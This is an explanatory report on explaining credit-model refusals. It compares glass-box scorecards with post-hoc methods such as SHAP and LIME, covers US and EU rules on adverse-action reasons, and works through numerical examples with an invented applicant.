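# Explainable AI in high-stakes financial decisions: the cost of post-hoc explanation and the glass-box alternative

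## Credit models and the two ways to explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how to give people the reasons for a computer model's output. Lending is one of its main uses, because banks rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers, bank staff and regulators all want to know the reasons. The example throughout is an invented applicant who has used 85% of their credit card limits, missed two payments and has 14 months of credit history. The lender's model rates the applicant as too risky, and the lender refuses the loan. To find out why, the lender can either run a separate procedure on the finished model to work out what drove the result, or use a model simple enough that a person can read the reason directly from it.

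### From a credit record to a decision

A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant to estimate how likely they are to default, or fail to repay. The best-known example in the United States is the FICO score, which generally runs from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. According to FICO (2026), the company that produces it, about 35% of the score is based on payment history, 30% on amounts owed, 15% on the length of the credit history, and 10% each on the mix of credit types and on new credit. The applicant's three facts fall in the three heaviest categories. These percentages are only a rough guide to any one person's score, since the importance of each item depends on the rest of the file.

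A score of this kind ranks people. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter dating from 2007 in the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, describes FICO scores as ranking consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. A probability of default is instead the estimated chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, often a year. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines default for banks that use their own estimates to calculate capital. A borrower is in default when more than 90 days late on a material debt, or when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. National supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for retail loans. Two sound models can give the same person different probabilities because they use different definitions of default and different periods.

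The lender turns the estimate into a decision by picking a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, it rejects an applicant whose estimated probability of default is 20%. The cut-off is a business choice that, according to the FDIC chapter, each bank makes to suit its appetite for risk. A lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a 10% probability of default, because one loss cancels nine gains. A lender with higher margins could set the cut-off at 25% and approve the same applicant.

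Lenders often judge a model by how well it ranks borrowers by risk. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a model gave default risks of 9% and 4% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 6%, 3% and 2% to three who repaid. Of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, five are in the right order. The exception is the defaulter at 4%, who ranks below the borrower at 6% who repaid. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

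If all five estimates are doubled, their order and the AUC stay the same, but two of the five borrowers now lie above the 10% cut-off, and one of those two repaid. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are right. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) also point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a lender usually sees who repays only among the people it lent to. The AUC that a lender measures on its own loans therefore leaves out people like the applicant.

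### The points scorecard

Statistical credit scoring goes back to at least 1941. By the 1990s the industry had settled on logistic regression, and according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. Logistic regression adds up one weighted contribution per input. The total is the log odds of default, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. For the applicant, whose chance of default is 20%, that is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.

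Lenders often rewrite the formula as a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. An invented scorecard with three rows is enough to reproduce the applicant's refusal:

| Characteristic | Safest band | Middle band | Riskiest band | Applicant's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of card limits used | under 30%: 10 | 30% to 69%: 6 | 70% or more: 3 | 3 |
| Missed payments | none: 10 | one: 7 | two or more: 4 | 4 |
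| Length of credit history | five years or more: 10 | two to five years: 9 | under two years: 7 | 7 |

Ten points equal one unit of log odds, so an applicant with *S* points has a default probability of 1/(1 + e^(*S*/10)). The maximum score of 30 points gives a probability of 4.7%. This applicant's 14 points give 20%, and the 10% cut-off is at 22 points.

The points come from data on past borrowers. Suppose the band of 70% or more holds 30% of all defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters. The logarithm of the ratio of these shares, ln 3 or 1.1, is the band's "weight of evidence". If the band under 30% holds 20% of defaulters and 50% of non-defaulters, its weight of evidence is ln 0.4, or −0.9. The regression multiplies these values by a coefficient. It fits the coefficients for all rows together to allow for overlap between the rows. With a coefficient of 0.35, the two bands differ by 0.7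 in log odds, which corresponds to the 7-point gap in the table.

The full calculation behind the refusal is now visible. The applicant is 8 points short. Compared with someone in the safest band of every row, the applicant loses 7 points for card use, 6 for missed payments and 3 for the short history. Cutting card use to under 30% would bring the total to 21, still one point too few. However, the size of each loss depends on the comparison. Compared with someone in the middle band of every row, the applicant loses 3 points each for card use and missed payments, and neither is the main reason for the refusal.

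The simplicity that makes a scorecard clear also limits what it can capture. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) notes that banding discards information. On the invented scorecard, someone at 71% of their limits gets the same 3 points as someone at 99%. Adding the rows up separately is a further restriction. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that 85% card use has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. On the invented scorecard, the person with the clean fifteen-year file would pass with 23 points but would still lose the same 7 points for card use. If heavy card use is a warning sign mainly among people who also miss payments, the scorecard will not reflect that unless its builder adds a row for the combination.

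### Boosted trees and neural networks

Gradient-boosted trees can pick up such combinations without anyone specifying them. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a few yes-or-no splits and assigns a number to each group. Training starts with the same estimated probability of default for everyone, say 5%. A borrower who defaulted then has an error of 0.95, and one who repaid has an error of −0.05. The algorithm fits a small tree to these errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to each borrower's log odds, and recomputes the errors. It repeats these steps with a new tree each time, often several hundred times. One tree might split borrowers at 70% card use, then split the heavy users by missed payments, and add 0.05 to the log odds only of heavy users who missed payments.

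Any one of these trees is easy to read, but their sum is not. With 500 trees, each three splits deep, calculating the applicant's result takes 1,500 comparisons and adds up 500 small numbers. Card use may appear in hundreds of the trees, alongside different inputs each time. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) says this mixing of inputs within trees makes a single input's contribution hard to gauge. The lender also has nothing like a scorecard's table of coefficients to show a regulator.

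A neural network mixes its inputs even more thoroughly. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it and applies a non-linear function to the result. Even a small network, with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units, has 5,569 adjustable numbers, and beyond the first layer none of them relates only to card use or any other single input. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) say in *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, that nobody can conclusively trace a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs.

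Such models are usually called black-box models. In a lender's boosted trees, for example, the route from inputs to output is too long for a person to follow, even if the lender publishes every number in them. The term can also suggest secrecy, but that is a separate property, since even a simple scorecard can be a trade secret.

A list of the most important inputs can look much the same for two models that behave quite differently. In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) compared a simple linear model of default with a machine-learning model estimated from data on 6 million British mortgages. With few exceptions, the same inputs drove both models overall, and the age of the mortgage was the most important in each. But when plotted, the effect of the interest rate was a straight line in the linear model and a muddled scatter of dots in the machine-learning model.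 A reader could extend the line to predict the risk at a rate of 10%, which was outside the plotted range, but could not do the same with the scatter.

### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

A glass-box model is one whose structure a person can read to see why it produced its output. Scorecards are glass-box models, as are decision trees with a handful of splits and additive models, which replace the scorecard's bands with a curve for each input. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate procedure after training. This procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals. For example, it can change the applicant's card use from 85% to 30%, leave the rest of the file alone, run the model again and record how far the probability of default falls. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), the study behind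 the mortgage comparison, used this approach, altering inputs singly and in combination and averaging the effects. SHAP, the family of methods that dominates later discussion, is based on the same kind of average.

The scorecard's calculation is also its explanation, since the lender arrived at 14 by adding 3, 4 and 7. A post-hoc explanation is a second calculation about the first, and it can be wrong about the model even when the model is right about the applicant. A glass-box model avoids this problem, but its readable form may fit borrowers' behaviour less well.

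Readability is also a matter of degree. A scorecard with 200 rows is a glass box in principle, but few people could understand all of it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. They expect that supervisors deciding whether a model is explainable will often answer "yes, to a certain extent".

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all applicants. Glass-box models and post-hoc methods can each provide both kinds. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, pairs glass-box models with global explanation and post-hoc methods with local explanation. This fairly describes common practice, though Wilson's own catalogue of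 post-hoc methods includes global ones. The scorecard's full points table explains the model globally, and the applicant's 3, 4 and 7 explain one result locally. Jung and Bracke got a global picture of their black-box model by averaging thousands of local explanations. However, Bracke and colleagues found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, so the leading driver on average may have mattered little for a particular borrower.

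Researchers and standards bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for whether a person can be given the reason a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for whether a person can understand how the model's inner workings produced it. They note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reverses these definitions. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) uses "interpretability" for both the how and the why. In this report, an interpretable model is a glass-box model, which excludes black-box models with post-hoc explanations. An explanation is any account of why a model gave its output.

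### Who is asking

*Explaining why the computer says 'no'*, an article from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, argues for "sufficient interpretability" and says that how much explanation is enough depends partly on the audience. At least four people might want to know why the applicant was refused, and they need different information.

The loan officer must decide whether to let the result stand. The two missed payments may have been a bank's error, or the high card use may have followed a single medical bill. The officer wants to know which facts led to the result in order to check whether any are wrong or misleading and whether there are grounds to override the model. Basel Committee standards allow such overrides but require banks to set guidelines for them and track how the overridden cases turn out.

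The validator, who checks the model independently inside the bank, asks whether it is sound. One refusal provides little evidence of that, so the validator needs to see whether estimated risk rises across the whole range of card use, and for which borrowers the model performs poorly. The same Basel standards require the bank to document any circumstances in which a statistical model does not work effectively.

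A bank must show its supervisor that it understands its model well enough to rely on it. Supervisors tend to want more information than banks expect to give. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* describes a preliminary study by Kuiper and colleagues in which supervisory authorities considered every type of information discussed relevant, while banks considered only some of it relevant. In its guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) asks for both global and local explanations when a machine-learning model's workings are not straightforward. Banks should be able to show what each risk driver contributes across all predictions and what the key drivers contribute to each one.

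The applicant wants to know what in their own record led to the decision and what would change it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may get more from being told what would have changed the result than from a technical account. On the invented scorecard, the applicant could pay the cards down to under 30% of their limits and wait ten months, until the credit history reaches two years. That would give 23 points, enough to pass. According to Sudjianto and Burakov's summary of the rules in the United States, a lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them.

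## What a refused applicant must be told

A US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, the applicant has a right to the specific reasons. EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and gives people a right to learn how the computer used their data, so a refusal letter that satisfies US law can fall short of EU law.

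### Specific reasons under US law

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, as Congress amended it in 1976. Regulation B supplies the detail. When a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account or turning down a request for a higher credit limit, the reasons it gives "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". It is not enough to say that the decision followed the lender's internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter telling the applicant only that they scored 14 points against a pass mark of 22 would therefore break the rule.

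The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for Regulation B. Its official commentary on the notice, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal one. It must give the true reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB does not set a fixed number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

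The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The full explanation an applicant receives could be "share of card limits used, missed payments, length of credit history".

Which factors count as the principal ones depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, a comparison with all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard has these averages:

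| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Applicant's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Applicant's shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of card limits used | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments | 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Length of credit history | 7 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 2.5 |

Card use is the main reason under one comparison and missed payments under the other, and both answers are lawful. With three factors, the choice of comparison hardly matters because the letter can list them all. But a lender whose model has 40 factors will usually name four, so the choice can affect which ones the applicant hears about. Both of the CFPB's methods also need a separate score for each factor. Boosted trees don't provide these scores as a scorecard does, so lenders that use them turn to SHAP and similar methods.

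When a lender uses both a scorecard and a loan officer's judgment, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scorecard but the officer then refuses them, the lender must give the factors that the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer decides to refuse, the reasons must come from both stages.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries). This list does not replace the lender's own reasons, because a FICO score and the lender's scorecard are different models, and different facts may have determined their results.

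### Two circulars on complex models, and their withdrawal

None of these rules was written with neural networks in mind, and a lender might not know which inputs led its model to refuse someone. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. The CFPB relied on two purposes that courts had found in the Act. Lenders who know they will have to explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and borrowers who know the reasons can improve their record or correct a mistake. If one of the applicant's two missed payments was really a bank's error, the letter could help them discover it.

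In an endnote to the circular, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. A lender must therefore be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. On this view, a lender could not simply run SHAP and copy the top four inputs into the letter. But the CFPB did not say how a lender should check this accuracy or how much error it would tolerate.

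A second circular, 2023-03, followed in September 2023, and the CFPB (2024) printed it in the Federal Register the next April. It concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if the real one is missing. For instance, if a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation, even if the lender believes profession matters because it predicts income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to say more than "purchasing history", and might need to name the type of shop or the goods.

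The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the cost of compliance. It also planned less enforcement, and saw no strong reason for anyone to have relied on documents that were not binding. The CFPB said that much of its guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not specifically criticize these two circulars. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

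The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars, which the CFPB had described as general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on lenders. The official commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, so a post-hoc method that picks out the wrong factor produces an inaccurate notice, with or without the 2022 endnote. Lenders that send inaccurate notices are now less likely to be caught, because the CFPB has said it will enforce only where statutes require it to. That leaves more of the enforcement to other regulators, the states and applicants who sue.

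The CFPB made the next change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April. It took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. That test let a borrower challenge a neutral-looking lending policy that harmed, say, one ethnic group more than others and had no legitimate justification, without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

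The rule did not amend the notice duty in § 1002.9, and the CFPB stated that the rule created no new or revised disclosure requirements. However, an applicant can now do less with the notice. Before July 2026, a letter naming a factor that counts mainly against one ethnic group could have been the start of an effects-test claim. On the CFPB's reading, the applicant must now show that the lender treated the group differently or deliberately used the factor as a stand-in for ethnicity. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act itself allows effects-test claims, so the courts could still disagree with the CFPB.

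### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the EU, an applicant's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing credit is the kind of decision it covers, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so the applicant does not have to invoke it. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful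 information about the logic involved".

Article 22 plainly applies if the lender's computer refuses everyone above the 10% cut-off. It was less clear whether it applied when one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. This happened in the SCHUFA case, named after Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and said the bank had made the decision.

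The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The law firm TLT explains that the Court also worried that if only the bank had to explain the decision, the borrower would learn little, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on the score. It may well not cover a lender whose loan officers weigh an outside score as one of many factors.

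In a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another scoring company, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her automated credit assessment. The Swiss legal centre CDBF reports that a Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, her data and the mathematical formula behind her score.

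The CJEU set a different standard. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company may be able to do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that a detailed step-by-step description fails for the same reason. Earlier guidelines had stated only that a company need not necessarily disclose its full algorithm.

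For the invented applicant, the formula would be 1/(1 + e^(*S*/10)), where *S* is their total points. The formula is exact, but most people couldn't use it, and a printout of 500 boosted trees would be even less useful. A lender with boosted trees therefore has to simplify, but its explanation must still describe what the model actually did. The European standard has the same problem as the American one, because a post-hoc explanation can be clear but wrong.

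A lender that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds to these rights. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and requires member states to apply their national rules from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes the right to receive a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, to give their own view, and to ask the lender to review the decision. Unlike Article 22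 of the GDPR, the directive applies even when the processing is not the sole basis for the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system the right to ask the lender what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for borrowers already covered by the directive and the GDPR. It could matter more for mortgage applicants when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a model.

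The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. The delay may not cover Article 86, which is in the Act's chapter on remedies, separate from the high-risk duties. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so applicants would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

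### Which letters would pass?

Here are six ways the lender could explain the refusal. The verdicts come from applying the rules to invented wordings, so a court could disagree with some of them.

| Explanation in the letter | Regulation B | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | Fails: no specific reason | Fails: does not show which data the lender used |
| "Insufficient income." | Fails: the scorecard does not use income | Fails: does not describe the procedure actually applied |
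| "Missed payments." | Fails: leaves out card use, another principal reason | Fails: leaves out some of the data used |
| The formula and the applicant's total | Fails: does not name the principal reasons | Fails: a formula alone is not intelligible enough |
| "Share of card limits used; missed payments; length of credit history." | Passes | Probably fails: names the data but not how the lender used them |
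| "You use 85% of your card limits, have missed two payments and have 14 months of credit history. This gave you 14 points, and we require 22. With card use under 30% and a two-year history, you would have had 23." | Passes | Probably passes |

The fifth wording shows most clearly how American and European rules differ. An American lender only has to list the factors. It does not have to say that 85% is too high or that paying off the cards would help. A European applicant who asks for an explanation should learn how the lender used each fact. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender would also have to tell the applicant that the assessment was automated and that they can ask for a person to review it.

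Even the sixth wording leaves the lender to choose which route to approval to mention. If one of the missed payments was a bank's error, the applicant could gain 24 points by having it corrected and bringing card use under 30%, without the ten-month wait for a longer credit history. Neither the American rule nor the CJEU's press release specifies which route the lender should mention.

### What people understand from an explanation

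A letter can meet the legal standard and still be of little use to its reader. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has no specific rule requiring firms to explain how AI assesses creditworthiness. They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, asked them to accept or challenge each decision, and paid them for correct answers.

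The algorithm behind the five decisions was a simple decision tree that the researchers built from real credit files. Two of the decisions, one approval and one refusal, were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of debt collection accounts. In the last, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

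The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The baseline showed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it used them, alongside the average for past applicants. The "factors" version listed only the data the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each. A combined version added averages and data sources to the list of factors. The fullest version also gave the exact decision rule. The table shows the percentage of participants for the baseline and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the others.

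| Outcome | All data (baseline) | Factors | Combined | Combined, with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged decisions correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
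| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important factor but worse at noticing when its reasoning was poor. Adding the exact rule did the most harm, reducing the share who challenged the refusal that was based on one factor from 71% with the combined version to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to test it. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that more information can make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

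The "factors" version is the closest to an American notice, though it gives more detail. It slightly helped people catch wrong data, which is one purpose of the notice. The baseline did best overall but would be unlawful as a US notice, because it mixed factors the algorithm had used with others it had not. The poor results for the exact rule fit the CJEU's view that a formula is not an adequate explanation, although the Court's concern was whether people could understand the formula, and people here did worse even with a simple rule.

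The experiment is a limited guide to real letters. Participants judged invented cases and had no loan of their own at stake. Every group received an explanation, so the results cannot show whether any of the four is better than none. Two of the three wrongful refusals were counted as wrong only because the researchers' own prediction of missed payments differed from the algorithm's. The researchers also did not test the form of explanation that the CJEU suggested, a statement of what the applicant could have changed.

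Participants who saw the exact rule judged the decisions least accurately, even though about 78% of them thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw the baseline. A lender that asked its customers which explanation they preferred would therefore probably have picked the wrong one.

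## How to explain one decision of a black-box model

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with gradient-boosted trees that use the same three facts about each applicant. The trees put the applicant's probability of default at 24%, and the lender still refuses the loan because its limit is 10%. This model has no table of points, so to explain the refusal the lender has to run altered versions of the applicant's file through it, as the common post-hoc methods do.

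To explain a high prediction, the lender needs a lower one to compare it with. Take a reference applicant who uses 20% of their card limits, has no missed payments and has ten years of credit history. The model gives this person a 5% probability of default, which leaves a gap of 19 percentage points to explain. Mixing the two files produces six more predictions:

| Facts taken from the refused applicant | Predicted default rate |
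| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Card use | 9% |
| Missed payments | 11% |
| Short history | 6% |
| Card use and missed payments | 21% |
| Card use and short history | 10% |
| Missed payments and short history | 12% |
| All three | 24% |

The share of the 19 points due to card use depends on what else is in the file. Raising the reference applicant's card use to 85% adds 4 points. The same change adds 12 points, from 12% to 24%, in a file that already has the missed payments and the short history.

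### Shapley values

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) answers the question by averaging. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the 19 points are the winnings. Start with the reference file, switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far each switch moves the prediction. Three inputs allow six orders:

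| Order of switching | Card use | Missed payments | Short history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card use, missed payments, history | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Card use, history, missed payments | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Missed payments, card use, history | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Missed payments, history, card use | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| History, card use, missed payments | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| History, missed payments, card use | 12 | 6 | 1 |
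| **Average** | **7.67** | **9.67** | **1.67** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 19. The general formula gives the same result without listing every order. For an input *i* out of *n* inputs:

φ(*i*) = sum over *G* of [ |*G*|! × (*n* − |*G*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*G* and *i*) − *v*(*G*) ]

*G* stands for any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |*G*| is its number of inputs. *v*(*G*) is the prediction when the inputs in *G* take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference applicant's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *G* come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. For card use, that gives 4/3 + 10/6 + 4/6 + 12/3 = 7.67. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo derived the same weights from first principles,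 as a way to explain refusals, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the whole gap. Symmetry means that two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal attributions. The null-player axiom means that an input that never changes the prediction gets zero. Linearity (or additivity) means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, so a lender can explain each of 500 trees separately and add up the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a slightly different list. It includes "consistency", which means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every group, that input's attribution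 must not fall.

Dividing the 19 points into separate and joint effects shows what the axioms do. Card use adds 4 points by itself, missed payments add 6 and the short history adds 1. Another 6 points appear only when card use and missed payments occur together, and the last 2 only when all three do. The axioms require an equal split of every joint effect, so card use gets 4 + 6/2 + 2/3 = 7.67. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, sketches the proof that the formula is unique, which uses the same breakdown. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the 500 trees assigns half of a joint effect to card use.

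The split also doesn't show which points came from features acting together. Without the missed payments, the model gives the applicant a 10% probability of default, and the lender would approve the loan. Someone who reads 9.67 points as the effect of the missed payments would expect a probability of 14.33% without them, and would wrongly conclude that the lender would still refuse.

Nair and colleagues and the textbook chapter both prefer calculating attributions in log odds, the scale on which such models usually add up their parts. On this scale, the gap between the two applicants is 1.79, with 0.92 for missed payments, 0.71 for card use and 0.16 for the short history. These proportions are nearly the same as before, but the joint effect of card use and missed payments falls from about a third of the gap to 8%. Most of the interaction came from using percentages, because the same change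 in log odds moves the probability by more percentage points at 11% than at 5%.

### How to fill in a missing input

To calculate a prediction "with card use only", the lender must still fill in the other two fields. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) lists three common ways to do so.

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to use the values of a single reference applicant, the baseline, as in the tables above. Nair and colleagues use this version, called baseline Shapley. It requires only runs of the model, and it explicitly explains why one applicant scored worse than another. A different reference applicant would lead to different attributions. Mixing two applicants' values can also create a file that no real person could have. A card's percentage used is its balance divided by its limit, so replacing only one of these three values makes them inconsistent.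 Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three together.

The second way replaces the single reference applicant with reference data, also called background data. To calculate *v*(card use), the lender sets card use to the applicant's 85% in, say, 1,000 reference files, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. By linearity, this gives the same attributions as explaining the applicant against each reference file and averaging the results. Nadel and Wettenstein consider this second way the most accurate of the three.

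The lender can fill the missing fields from all the reference files, or only from those that resemble the applicant on the known inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using similar files, but most of their methods for estimating it assume that the inputs are independent, which amounts to using all the files. Suppose the model ignores how many cards a person holds, but people with many cards tend to use more of their limits. If the lender draws only from similar files, learning the number of cards changes the average prediction, so that input gets an attribution even though the model never used it. Because a US refusal notice may name only factors that the lender scored, the textbook chapter recommends drawing from all the files, although this produces more unrealistic combinations of inputs.

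The third way is available only for trees and needs no reference applicants. Whenever a tree splits on a missing input, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training borrowers who went each way. Its main attraction is speed. Take a tree that adds 0.05 to the log odds of heavy card users who missed payments, and nothing for anyone else. It splits on card use first, where 30% of the training borrowers counted as heavy users, and then on missed payments, which 40% of the heavy users had. The tree's output for the applicant is:

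- 0.05 if both facts are known
- 0.02 if only card use is known (40% of 0.05)
- 0.015 if only missed payments are known (30% of 0.05)
- 0.006 if neither is known

The Shapley values are 0.0245 for card use and 0.0195 for missed payments.

A second tree uses the same splits in the opposite order and makes the same prediction for every borrower. The training population is also the same: 20% of borrowers missed payments, and 60% of those were heavy users. But card use now gets 0.012 and missed payments 0.032, so missed payments are now the main reason. The attributions depend partly on how the training algorithm happened to arrange the tree, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

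A lender can easily use one treatment while believing it uses another. The textbook chapter recommends independent draws, but its sample notices come from a built-in XGBoost function that relies on training counts.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A model that is complicated overall may still be nearly linear for files close to the applicant's, so LIME fits a small linear model to that neighbourhood and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation.

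It starts by making altered copies of the applicant's file and running them through the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example with 5,000 copies. If each of the three inputs can take either the applicant's value or the reference applicant's value, there are only eight possible files, and the first table above already lists their predictions.

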